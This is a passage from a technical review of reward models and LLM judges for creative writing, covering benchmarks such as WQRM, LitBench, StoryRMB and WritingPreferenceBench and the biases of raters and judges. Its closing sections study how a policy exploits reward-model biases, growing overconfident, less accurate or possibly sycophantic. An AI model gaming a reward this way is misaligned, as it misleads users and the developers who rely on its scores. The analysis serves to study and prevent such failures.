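WQRM has learned more than how to spot AI text. On the LAMP test set, where every version began as an AI draft, it beats the detector by 16 points. In Style Mimic, people wrote both texts, so detecting AI text doesn't help, but WQRM still picks the well-known author's text in about 101 of 150 pairs. No one judged those pairs. The researchers assumed that a well-known author such as Joan Didion writes better than an imitator, which is probably true for most pairs but perhaps not all.

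WQRM's 51.0% on LM Arena is no better than guessing. Individual readers disagree a lot, which may limit how well any model can predict these public votes, but it can't fully explain WQRM's result, because the best model that Li and colleagues trained with human critiques got 65.2% on votes from this part of the benchmark. WQRM may have learned preferences that the site's users don't share. It may also judge long responses poorly, since LAMP contains paragraphs of 150 to 400 words while the Arena responses run to about 2,000. Professional writers' verdicts on the Arena responses would separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

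### A blind test with nine writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on new text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, a model the researchers trained on LAMP's edits produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that WQRM scored below the draft. Nine writers, recruited through leading MFA programmes, then ranked the draft, the highest-scoring version and a random one of the remaining versions without knowing which was which. Three writers ranked each set.

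The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Selecting an edit with WQRM therefore improved the average rank more than editing alone did. This comparison may understate WQRM's contribution, since the researchers had already used it to remove the worst edits before picking one at random.

In one set, the narrator gives his first novel to his father, who predicts that he will be a great writer. WQRM gave the draft 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the best edit 6.84, and the experts ranked the three versions in the same order. The draft ends by comparing the father's belief to a compass, "gently reminding me of where I've been and where I might yet go." The best edit is about a third shorter and ends with "I swear I can still hear him now."

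Over all pairs, the experts agreed with WQRM 66% of the time, and agreement was higher when the score gap was larger. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-point gap would mean a 95% preference rate, and an 80% rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, so a developer can't treat a point on WQRM's scale as equivalent to a point on the Bradley–Terry scale.

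This is good evidence that WQRM can choose between edits of an AI paragraph, but the test suited it unusually well because the texts were the same kind it had trained on and the judges had much the same training as the writers who had edited LAMP. The judges also preferred WQRM's choice in non-fiction and marketing, though the preference was clearest in fiction.

WQRM also responds to small changes. The researchers undid the edits in LAMP's test paragraphs and put them back one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by 0.2, although WQRM had trained only on paragraphs with all of their edits or none. A policy could exploit this sensitivity by avoiding the faults that editors usually remove, even if the content of its writing is uninteresting.

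#### Scores for great writing

LAMP contains no outstanding prose, since even its best paragraphs are repaired AI drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each with a score of 7.5. They retrained WQRM and used it to score 50 passages by well-known authors, which had a median score of 8.9. Language models given about 30 words of instructions for each passage had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6.

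When the researchers gave much more detailed instructions, up to 200 words long, the newest models' median score rose to about 7.0, while MFA students working from the same details scored 8.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that models remain far behind trained writers and that WQRM has learned to recognise good human prose.

Neither conclusion is very secure. Every paragraph by a prizewinner got a 10 in training, regardless of its quality, and WQRM later scored passages by the same five authors, among others. The model may have learned to recognise published literary fiction rather than quality, and its preference for human writers comes partly from the scores the researchers assigned in the training data.

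### Turning Reddit votes into pairs

Readers' votes are far more plentiful than edits. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers where people post prompts, reply with stories, and upvote the stories they like. Two stories written for the same prompt can form a pair, with the one that has more upvotes as the winner.

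The number of upvotes a story gets depends partly on when it was posted. Suppose someone posts a prompt about the inherited dog. A story posted at 9 a.m. gets 120 upvotes, and another posted at 1 p.m. gets 40. The morning story may have won only because readers had four more hours to find it, so Fein and colleagues would discard this pair. If the afternoon story had won by 120 to 40, they would keep the pair, because that story won despite having less time to collect votes.

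They applied several such rules:

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each story has at least 10 upvotes | A handful of votes can be accidental |
| The winner's lead is at least 25% of its own votes | Near-ties say little about preference |
| The winner appeared later | Older stories have had more time to collect votes |
| Each story has at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (word pieces) | Fragments and very long stories |
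| Winners are longer than losers as often as they are shorter | Longer stories tend to get more votes |

Under the second rule, two stories with 14 and 10 votes form a pair, but two with 13 and 10 don't. For the last rule, the researchers first found that the longer story won in 65% of pairs. They then grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed pairs until neither longer nor shorter stories had an advantage.

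This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The test stories average 550 words.

The filtering seems to have been worth the lost data. Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times, and its accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at 65%. When they trained it on about a million pairs that followed the timing rule but weren't balanced for length, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Training on the much smaller filtered set gave better accuracy than either. Part of this advantage comes from the test, because Fein and colleagues filtered the test pairs by the same rules, and a model that prefers longer stories is bound to do badly on pairs balanced for length.

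#### What 78% accuracy means

The best scalar reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, picked the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. A generative reward model did almost as well. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 73%, while small open models used as judges got between 58% and 66%. So a small model trained on readers' votes beat a much larger one with no such training, though only by five percentage points.

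The 78% can't be compared with the accuracy ceilings calculated earlier for general readers, because those ceilings apply to a single reader's choice, while an upvote count combines many readers' reactions.

Reddit votes also reflect particular tastes. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist, clever wordplay or a punchline. In one, a tyrannical queen defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow, such as a science-fiction tale with too many characters and a constantly shifting point of view, but they didn't typically have bad grammar. A reward model trained on these votes may do well at picking short fiction that entertains the forum's readers, whom Fein and colleagues describe as disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. It may be less likely to reward a quiet story whose meaning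 depends on what the characters leave unsaid.

The researchers acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons. None of the rules would catch a story that got upvotes because its writer already had fans on the forum.

#### The same model on new AI stories

People wrote all the stories in LitBench, but developers need a reward model to judge AI writing. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 online crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The workers chose the story the model ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at this task.

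This result is weaker than it sounds, because people were comparing the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. If they preferred the higher-scored story only 57% of the time, the model's scores are probably of little use for choosing between two middling stories. Crowd workers may disagree so much that no model could do much better, but Fein and colleagues don't report how much these raters agreed. A later section describes what happened when researchers trained a policy on a LitBench reward model.

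### Should the model explain its choice?

In LitBench, the generative reward model's accuracy fell from about 78% to 72% when it had to explain its choice first, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. Fein and colleagues suggest that the reasoning adds noise. They also found that most features of LLM judges' explanations had little to do with whether the verdict was right. The clearest exception was plot, as judges that discussed it were right about 15% more often.

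In other experiments, however, rationales improved accuracy. One version of WQRM, based on Llama 3.1 70B and trained only on pairwise examples, scored 57.6% on the Writing Quality Benchmark. Chakrabarty and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a rationale for each training example, imitating a few written by professionals. Accuracy rose to 67.3% when Llama had to write the rationale itself, and to 70.2% when it received the rationale as part of its training input, even though it got none during the test. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reports a similar benefit on stories that experts had judged, where a generative reward model reached 68.3% and a Bradley–Terry model only 54.1%.

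These results may be compatible. Without reasons, the models in the last two experiments were not far above chance, so almost any extra guidance could help. LitBench's model had already learned to pick the winner in 78% of pairs, and explanations from another source could interfere with that. The way a model learns to reason also matters. In *Rewarding Creativity*, models first imitated written reasons, and reinforcement learning then added another 4.9 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on model size. Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation on LitBench in the EnGRICH experiments.

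### Building pairs with a presumed winner

Edits and votes both require people to react to particular texts. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, generated most of their training data automatically. They collected human stories from Reddit and the Chinese site Douban, and made pairs from them in three ways:

- **From two human stories.** The researchers took two Douban stories of the same genre or from the same author's column. GPT-4o invented a premise that fitted both, and the story with more readers became the winner. This produced about 6,000 pairs.
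- **From a rewrite.** A language model rewrote part of a human story, such as its ending, and the original became the winner. This produced about 30,000 pairs.
- **From a continuation.** Two language models continued the opening of a human story, but only one of them could see how the author had continued it. That model's version became the winner. This produced about 10,000 pairs.

The remaining pairs, about half of the set's roughly 94,000, contain no human writing. For some, a larger language model chose between two stories written by smaller models. For others, the researchers assumed that the larger model's story was better.

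In the dog story, a rewrite might keep the vet's counter but change the ending, so that the man suddenly remembers the dog's name. The reward model has to detect that the new ending spoils what came before. But in several prompts, the researchers ask for apparent improvements, such as prose that is "more evocative, poetic, and rhythmical" or more about the characters' inner conflicts. The label is correct only if the language model fails to improve the story. Xia and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 samples and also checked 20 of the continuation pairs.

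At first, the researchers used the original author's continuation of each story as the winner and a language model's as the loser. The resulting reward model was right less than 30% of the time on a test where guessing gives 25%. The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognise superficial differences between human and AI language instead of judging the stories. They removed this shortcut by having language models write both continuations.

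#### Choosing one story out of four

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark, StoryRMB, to test their reward model, StoryReward. Each of the benchmark's 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, and a reward model must give the best story the highest score. The version of StoryReward based on Qwen3-8B did so 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored only 61.4%, so the training data alone doesn't account for the Qwen version's success. Before this training, Qwen3-8B had scored 53.5% and Llama 24.3%.

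The benchmark's labels depend heavily on language models. For 624 of the items, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models then scored and ranked them. Xia and colleagues measured how far these rankings agreed with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If two judges put 80% of pairs in the same order, tau is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The average tau was below 0.6 for 230 items, and graduates studying English ranked those stories themselves. For the other 394, the graduates saw the language models' combined ranking and only had to confirm it. If they couldn't decide, the models' ranking was kept.

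The other 509 items have one story by a Reddit user and three by language models. The researchers assumed that the human story was the best and asked raters only to confirm this. They dropped 91 items where the raters were unsure. So raters ranked the stories without being shown a proposed answer in only a fifth of the benchmark.

This matters because people who see a plausible ranking may accept it with less thought. A test by Xia and colleagues also suggests more directly that many labels reflect language models' taste. They tried an existing method for scoring stories with a language model, and it picked the benchmark's winner in 94% of the items written entirely by language models, but in only 54% of the items with a human story. They take the 94% as evidence that the scoring method works, but it could equally show that the benchmark rewards whatever language models like.

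Xia and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and two people ranked them independently, with a third settling any differences. StoryReward and other reward models then each chose the best story for each premise. Compared with each other model's choice, StoryReward's was ranked lower less than 30% of the time. This is better evidence than the 75.0% figure, because no language model had proposed an answer.

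The researchers also replaced the pairs, one kind at a time, with an equal number of AI-written pairs, assuming that the larger model's story was better. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the rewrites, 2.2 without the continuations and 1.1 without the pairs based on readership. The readership pairs may have mattered least only because there were so few of them. Because language models proposed so many of the labels, this benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring what real readers contributed.

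### Does one model's taste carry over to another test?

If each of these reward models had learned something general about literary quality, it should do reasonably well on the others' tests. The table below shows the main results. Its last column corrects for chance as kappa does, so that two-way and four-way choices are easier to compare.

| Model | Who judged | What they compared | Accuracy | Chance level | Corrected for chance |
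|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | Experts, site users, or nobody | Writing Quality Benchmark pairs | 74.3% | 50% | 0.49 |
| WQRM | Nine writers | Versions of an AI paragraph | 66% | 50% | 0.32 |
| WQRM | LM Arena users | Two chatbots' responses | 51.0% | 50% | 0.02 |
| WQRM | Language models and English students | Four stories in StoryRMB | 24.0% | 25% | −0.01 |
| Skywork | Experts, site users, or nobody | Writing Quality Benchmark pairs | 60.5% | 50% | 0.21 |
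| Skywork | Language models and English students | Four stories in StoryRMB | 31.0% | 25% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Experts, site users, or nobody | Writing Quality Benchmark pairs | 40.9% | 50% | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Language models and English students | Four stories in StoryRMB | 66.3% | 25% | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | Reddit voters | Two human stories | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
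| LitBench reward model | Reddit voters | Two human stories | 78% | 50% | 0.56 |
| LitBench reward model | Crowd workers | Its best and worst AI stories | 57% | 50% | 0.14 |
| StoryReward (Qwen) | Language models and English students | Four stories in StoryRMB | 75.0% | 25% | 0.67 |

WQRM and GPT-4o rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks that tested both, so a developer who saw only one would choose the wrong model for the other. GPT-4o is the best existing model on StoryRMB but does worse than guessing on the Writing Quality Benchmark, mainly because it nearly always prefers an AI imitation to the *New Yorker* original. WQRM leads on its own benchmark but scores at chance on StoryRMB.

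The labels in StoryRMB can't fully explain WQRM's failure. In 509 of the 1,133 items, the winner is the only human story, and WQRM had chosen the human text in 99.8% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs. If it had matched that rate on these 509 items and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 59%. It got only 272 items right overall, so even if all of those were among the 509, it picked the human story in at most about half of them.

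The difference probably comes from the texts. Synthetic Mirror has paragraphs by celebrated authors, while the human stories in StoryRMB are by Reddit users. Xia and colleagues also told the competing models to write like "a thoughtful novelist, not an AI", which may have removed some of the habits that WQRM learned to penalise. Length could matter too, since StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words and WQRM was trained on paragraphs. But WQRM handled the long stories from the TTCW study fairly well, so length is unlikely to be the only cause. Xia and colleagues don't say which version of WQRM they used, and they may also have run it incorrectly.

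Much of the comparison is still missing. Neither team tested LitBench's reward model on the Writing Quality Benchmark or StoryRMB, and Xia and colleagues didn't test StoryReward on Reddit votes or on the expert rankings in the Writing Quality Benchmark. WritingPreferenceBench could serve as a common test. The two texts in each of its pairs are similar in length and free of grammatical errors, and trained evaluators scored them for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

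For now, a high score is evidence about only one group of judges and one kind of text. WQRM is reasonable for choosing among edits of an AI paragraph when the aim is to please writers with MFAs. LitBench's model is better suited to predicting which short story a large online forum will prefer. Neither model's results justify using it as a general measure of literary quality, particularly for training a policy, which will soon produce stories unlike any in the reward model's training data. A developer could first have the intended readers compare a few hundred of the policy's own stories and check how often the reward model predicts their choices. If it does no better than WQRM did on LM Arena, then even if it did well on its own benchmark, training on its scores would be pointless.

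## What do reward models and raters respond to besides quality?

A reward model can do well on its own benchmark and still give new stories higher scores for being long or using familiar phrasing. This bias may come from the raters, in which case even a model that predicted their votes perfectly would have it. Or the raters may have had a weaker bias, or none, and training the model strengthened or introduced it. Better instructions for raters may fix a bias in their votes but won't fix what training added.

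### What sways raters

People often choose the longer of two texts. On the Reddit forum behind LitBench, the longer story won 65% of pairs. Some of those longer stories may have been better, since length gives a writer more room to develop characters and may reflect more effort. The instructions raters receive also seem to matter, because Nvidia's trained raters gave helpfulness scores for HelpSteer2 that barely correlated with verbosity. To show that raters reward length itself, researchers would have to pad a story without improving it and see whether it won more votes. None of the fiction studies described here did this.

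There is less evidence on formatting. *Diverging Preferences* found that format played a part in 20% to 32% of the pairs that raters disagreed on, so raters evidently notice formatting but don't all prefer the same kind. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots. The paper warns that an answer's style, its opening lines and even how fast it appears can sway voters, but doesn't measure how much.

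Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists, among other problems with ratings, that raters under time pressure rely on superficial features and that raters who see both strengths and weaknesses in a response judge it by whichever stands out. The paper recommends offering an "unsure" option. Nvidia's raters didn't have one and couldn't even declare a tie.

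#### Familiar phrasing

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They explain this bias with established findings in cognitive psychology and say it causes much of *mode collapse*, the loss of variety in a language model's output after developers train it on human preferences.

The researchers measure familiarity with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which gives common phrases a high probability. According to the summary of this result in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to choose the response to which the base model gives a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more votes from the same kinds of raters doesn't help, because a reward model that estimated their preferences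 perfectly would still score conventional responses higher.

But two equally correct responses may not be equally well written. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which generated text was worse when its probability was very high or very low. It also cites a study in which making a model's word choices more random increased incoherence more than novelty. So raters who choose the more probable response may partly be avoiding bad sentences. A fairer test for fiction would match the texts on craft as well as correctness. The experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study preferred stories that differed from the rest, so the taste for familiarity isn't universal.

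### Does it matter who raters think wrote the text?

People judge the same writing more harshly when they believe an AI wrote it. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found this only for emotional first-person poems, with no meaningful effect on short stories. The same researchers later ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, their paper on these experiments in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, found a consistent penalty for both poems and stories. Telling readers that AI was used lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2% across all the experiments, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

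*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers tried to remove the penalty for AI writing. They replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots, told readers to judge coherence and logic instead of artistic merit, had them read articles about how capable AI is, and gave the program a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Readers were just as harsh when they thought a person had written the story with AI as a tool. The best explanation the researchers found was that readers considered the AI writing less authentic.

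A drop of 6.2% in ratings sounds small, but it can decide a close comparison. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the effect on choices. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some saw no author, some saw the true author, and some saw the labels swapped:

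| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's text | Language models choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Raters who supply training data usually compare two unlabeled AI responses, so bias against AI writing often affects both equally. It matters more when one text is human or sounds less like a chatbot. In the "Readers Prefer" study, experts saw no labels but may have guessed the source. They chose the prompted AI text 27% of the time, 23 points below an even split. Correctly labeling the Queneau and GPT-4 texts moved people's choices by 7.5 points. If suspicion affected the experts to the same degree, it would explain about a third of their preference for human prose. This estimate is rough, since people with MFAs may resent AI writing more than other readers do.

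*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that telling readers that AI had helped write an essay or story lowered their ratings, and often made them disagree more about the same text.

### What automatic judges add

The Queneau experiment is unusually clear evidence that language models can exaggerate a human bias, because people and models did the same task. Without labels, the models had no overall preference, but labels shifted their choices two and a half times as far as people's. Changing the wording to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" made little difference. When 14 models judged texts written by all 14, the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this bias during training, perhaps partly from human preference data, but they didn't test where it comes from. A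 developer can avoid it by not telling the judge who wrote each text.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* summarises earlier findings that LLM judges favour responses in a certain position, longer responses, and their own writing. The preference for their own writing may be a version of typicality bias, in which they favour any text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. In one study the paper cites, an LLM judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human prose.

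Model judges' preference for familiar prose may not come from raters. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a chatbot, makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. The preference could instead come from the model's earlier training to predict text, in which case changing the raters would do little to reduce it.

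### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build a benchmark in which only writing quality could decide which of two texts wins. The benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Fiction is one of its eight broad genres, and its 51 categories include fairy tales, martial-arts fiction, slogans, product manuals and meeting minutes.

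Two creative writing instructors outlined the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or obvious failure to follow the prompt.

Eleven professional raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest. They came from a rating service and had passed a test in critiquing creative texts, but the paper doesn't say whether any of them wrote for a living. Their eight hours of training included practice on 50 texts and discussion of disagreements. They gave each response a score from 0 to 3:

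- **3:** creative, stylish and good enough to publish
- **2:** competent but predictable
- **1:** formulaic
- **0:** fundamentally flawed or off-topic

The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the two texts had no large difference in length or similar distraction. They tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges on the result. The table shows all the reward models and three of the judges:

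| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
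| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%, while the best generative reward model reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors, and that judging creative writing may require a model to reason before it answers.

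#### Do reward models mainly detect errors?

Reward models score around 95% on RewardBench but close to chance on WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of errors from the texts. However, the two benchmarks also differ in subject, text length and who supplied the labels. A better experiment, which the researchers didn't try, would add errors to one text in each WritingPreferenceBench pair and measure how much the same models improved.

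They probably didn't remove all the errors either. Their full guidelines give a score of 1 to a text that is in the wrong language, uses awkward words or puts a subheading on every paragraph, and raters also checked whether a text followed instructions about themes and word counts. Half of the rejected Chinese texts scored about 1 or lower. A good error detector should have spotted many of those, so near-chance accuracy on the Chinese pairs is, if anything, evidence against the idea that these models are good at detecting errors.

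The average of 52.7% also includes AceMath, a 7-billion-parameter model built to score mathematics, whose difficulties with poetry are weak evidence about reward models for general chatbots. In seven of the eight genres, its English results match those of Skywork-Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter general model from a different developer, to a tenth of a percentage point. The two models' averages and standard deviations also match, so someone almost certainly copied a row by mistake. The latest version of the paper, dated 29 January 2026, still contains both rows.

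RM-Mistral performed better than chance, getting about 751 of the 1,200 English pairs right. Guessing would get about 600, and rarely more than 635. Leaving out all of AceMath's results and Skywork-Gemma's doubtful English score raises the scalar average only to 54.9%. That average now covers two models with complete results, whose English scores are nearly ten points apart, and Skywork-Gemma's Chinese score, which is too little data to show what scalar reward models can do in general.

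The 81.8% is also an unreliable guide to how well generative reward models perform, because it belongs to one model and the six generative scores in the table average about 65%. Another generative model of the same series and size scored 25 points lower in English, below the scalar RM-Mistral. Reasoning alone can't explain that gap, since both models reason before answering. Reasoning also didn't help o3, and it lowered accuracy on LitBench. The best model's reported score of 85.9% on English scripts is suspicious too. Nearly all the other models' scores on those scripts imply that there were 23 pairs, and no number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%.

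#### Longer winners and eleven poems

Ying and colleagues call their pairs length-matched, but their own statistics make this hard to believe:

| | English winners | English losers | Chinese winners | Chinese losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1,450 | 840 | 1,874 | 1,458 |
| Median length in words | 962 | 792 | 1,341 | 1,219 |
| Standard deviation | 1,802 | 593 | 1,968 | 1,311 |

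A few very long winners account for much of the length difference in English, but the median winner is also 21% longer than the median loser. The researchers think the greater spread reflects how much creative writing varies in length. It could also mean that trained raters prefer longer texts, or that some short texts fell below a required minimum. Two of the published sample prompts ask for at least 600 or 800 words.

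Any judge that favours length would benefit from this imbalance, but the size of the benefit is unknown because the paper doesn't report how often the longer text won. The imbalance casts more doubt on the 81.8% than on the scalar models' poor results, because if those models have the usual bias towards length, it should have raised their scores.

The paper's claim that models are wildly unstable across genres has a simpler explanation. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. Nearly every score in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, and the two models got two and nine of them right. A coin would do at least that badly or that well about one time in 15. (The paper promises at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but 51 categories of 20 would need 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are 600.)

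On English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and the average was 32%. There were only 23 pairs, but this suggests that the judges share preferences that the English raters didn't have. On Chinese fiction, the judges averaged 66%, compared with 53% on English fiction, so they can evidently recognise some of what raters value in a story. The overall figure of 53.9% therefore combines shared mistakes with real ability.

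The benchmark is evidence that a general reward model may judge creative writing poorly, as Skywork also did on the Writing Quality Benchmark. It doesn't show that such models mainly detect errors.

#### How newer judges do

LongJudgeBench, a June 2026 benchmark of long texts, reuses 263 of the pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested eight LLM judges on every pair, shown in both orders. The judges got between 51% and 64% right, with an average of 58%. Giving them a rubric made almost no difference.

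The published figures also make it possible to separate bad taste from position bias. If a judge changes its verdict when the order changes, it must be right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair whatever its taste. Removing those pairs shows how often the judge was right when it stuck to its choice:

| Judge, without a rubric | Accuracy | Pairs where order changed the verdict | Accuracy on the other pairs |
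|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek and Kimi have nearly the same accuracy, but for different reasons. Most of DeepSeek's verdicts depended on the order of the options. It agreed with the raters fairly often on the 100 pairs where its verdict was the same in both orders, though those may have been the easiest pairs. Kimi's verdicts were very consistent but barely related to the raters'. A developer could get more accurate verdicts from DeepSeek by asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers, but this would leave most pairs without a verdict, and it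 would hardly help with Kimi because Kimi's answers rarely contradict each other.

### Why correcting one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a reward model favors long responses, subtracting points for length can make responses shorter but worse. A reward model usually has several biases, and when one is reduced, the policy can still exploit the others.

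Suppose the man whose dog won't eat could get either of two replies. One is careful, 120 words long, and explains when he should go back to the vet. The other is ten words of breezy reassurance. The reward model recognises quality, but also adds one point per 100 words and up to 2.5 points for sounding certain:

| | Careful reply | Breezy reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Bonus for length | 1.2 | 0.1 |
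| Bonus for certainty | 0 | 2.5 |
| Reward | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Reward after removing the length bonus | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The length bonus was unjustified, but it happened to offset a worse bias. Once the developer removes it, the breezy reply wins.

Lamparth and colleagues produced a real case by training a small policy, Llama 3.2 3B, with a Skywork reward model. They changed the reward to:

new reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

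They set the length penalty's weight, λ, to 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. One likely explanation is that a policy can shorten its answers by dropping hedges, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

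The policy's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a correction worked or merely moved the problem, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. The outcome depends on what the policy writes under the new reward, and those texts aren't in the set.

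They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. On one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, length mattered more than before.

A length penalty could also encourage flattery of the kind that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people who had described a conflict in which they were in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the Llama experiment, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

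Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Their own check would still miss any habit that nobody thought to measure. Their experiments offer no direct evidence about stories, but a developer who penalises length in stories would also want to count clichés and tidy endings, and have people read the shorter stories.

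## What happens when a model is trained to score well on such a reward model?

During training, a reward model scores new texts written by the policy (the model being trained), rather than the fixed collection of texts used in a benchmark. The policy learns to write more of whatever scored well. If the reward model overrates some kind of story, the policy will write more of that kind, even if it was rare at the start.

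### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose one in 100 of the starting model's stories includes a lecture on the meaning of grief. Readers dislike the lectures, but the reward model gives these stories three extra points. About 2% of random pairs of stories contain exactly one with a lecture. Even if the reward model misranks all of those pairs, its accuracy drops by at most two percentage points, which a developer could easily miss.

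Training magnifies the mistake. By Lambert's formula for the optimal policy, three extra points multiply a story's chances relative to the others by e^(3/β). If the stories otherwise score the same, the lectures spread like this:

| Weight of the drift penalty (β) | Share of stories with a lecture |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% |

At β = 0.5, the average score rises by 2.4 points while readers like the stories less.

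Real training can go further wrong because a policy can also write things no rater has judged. For example, LitBench's reward model was not trained on stories longer than about 1,500 words, so its score for anything longer is an extrapolation.

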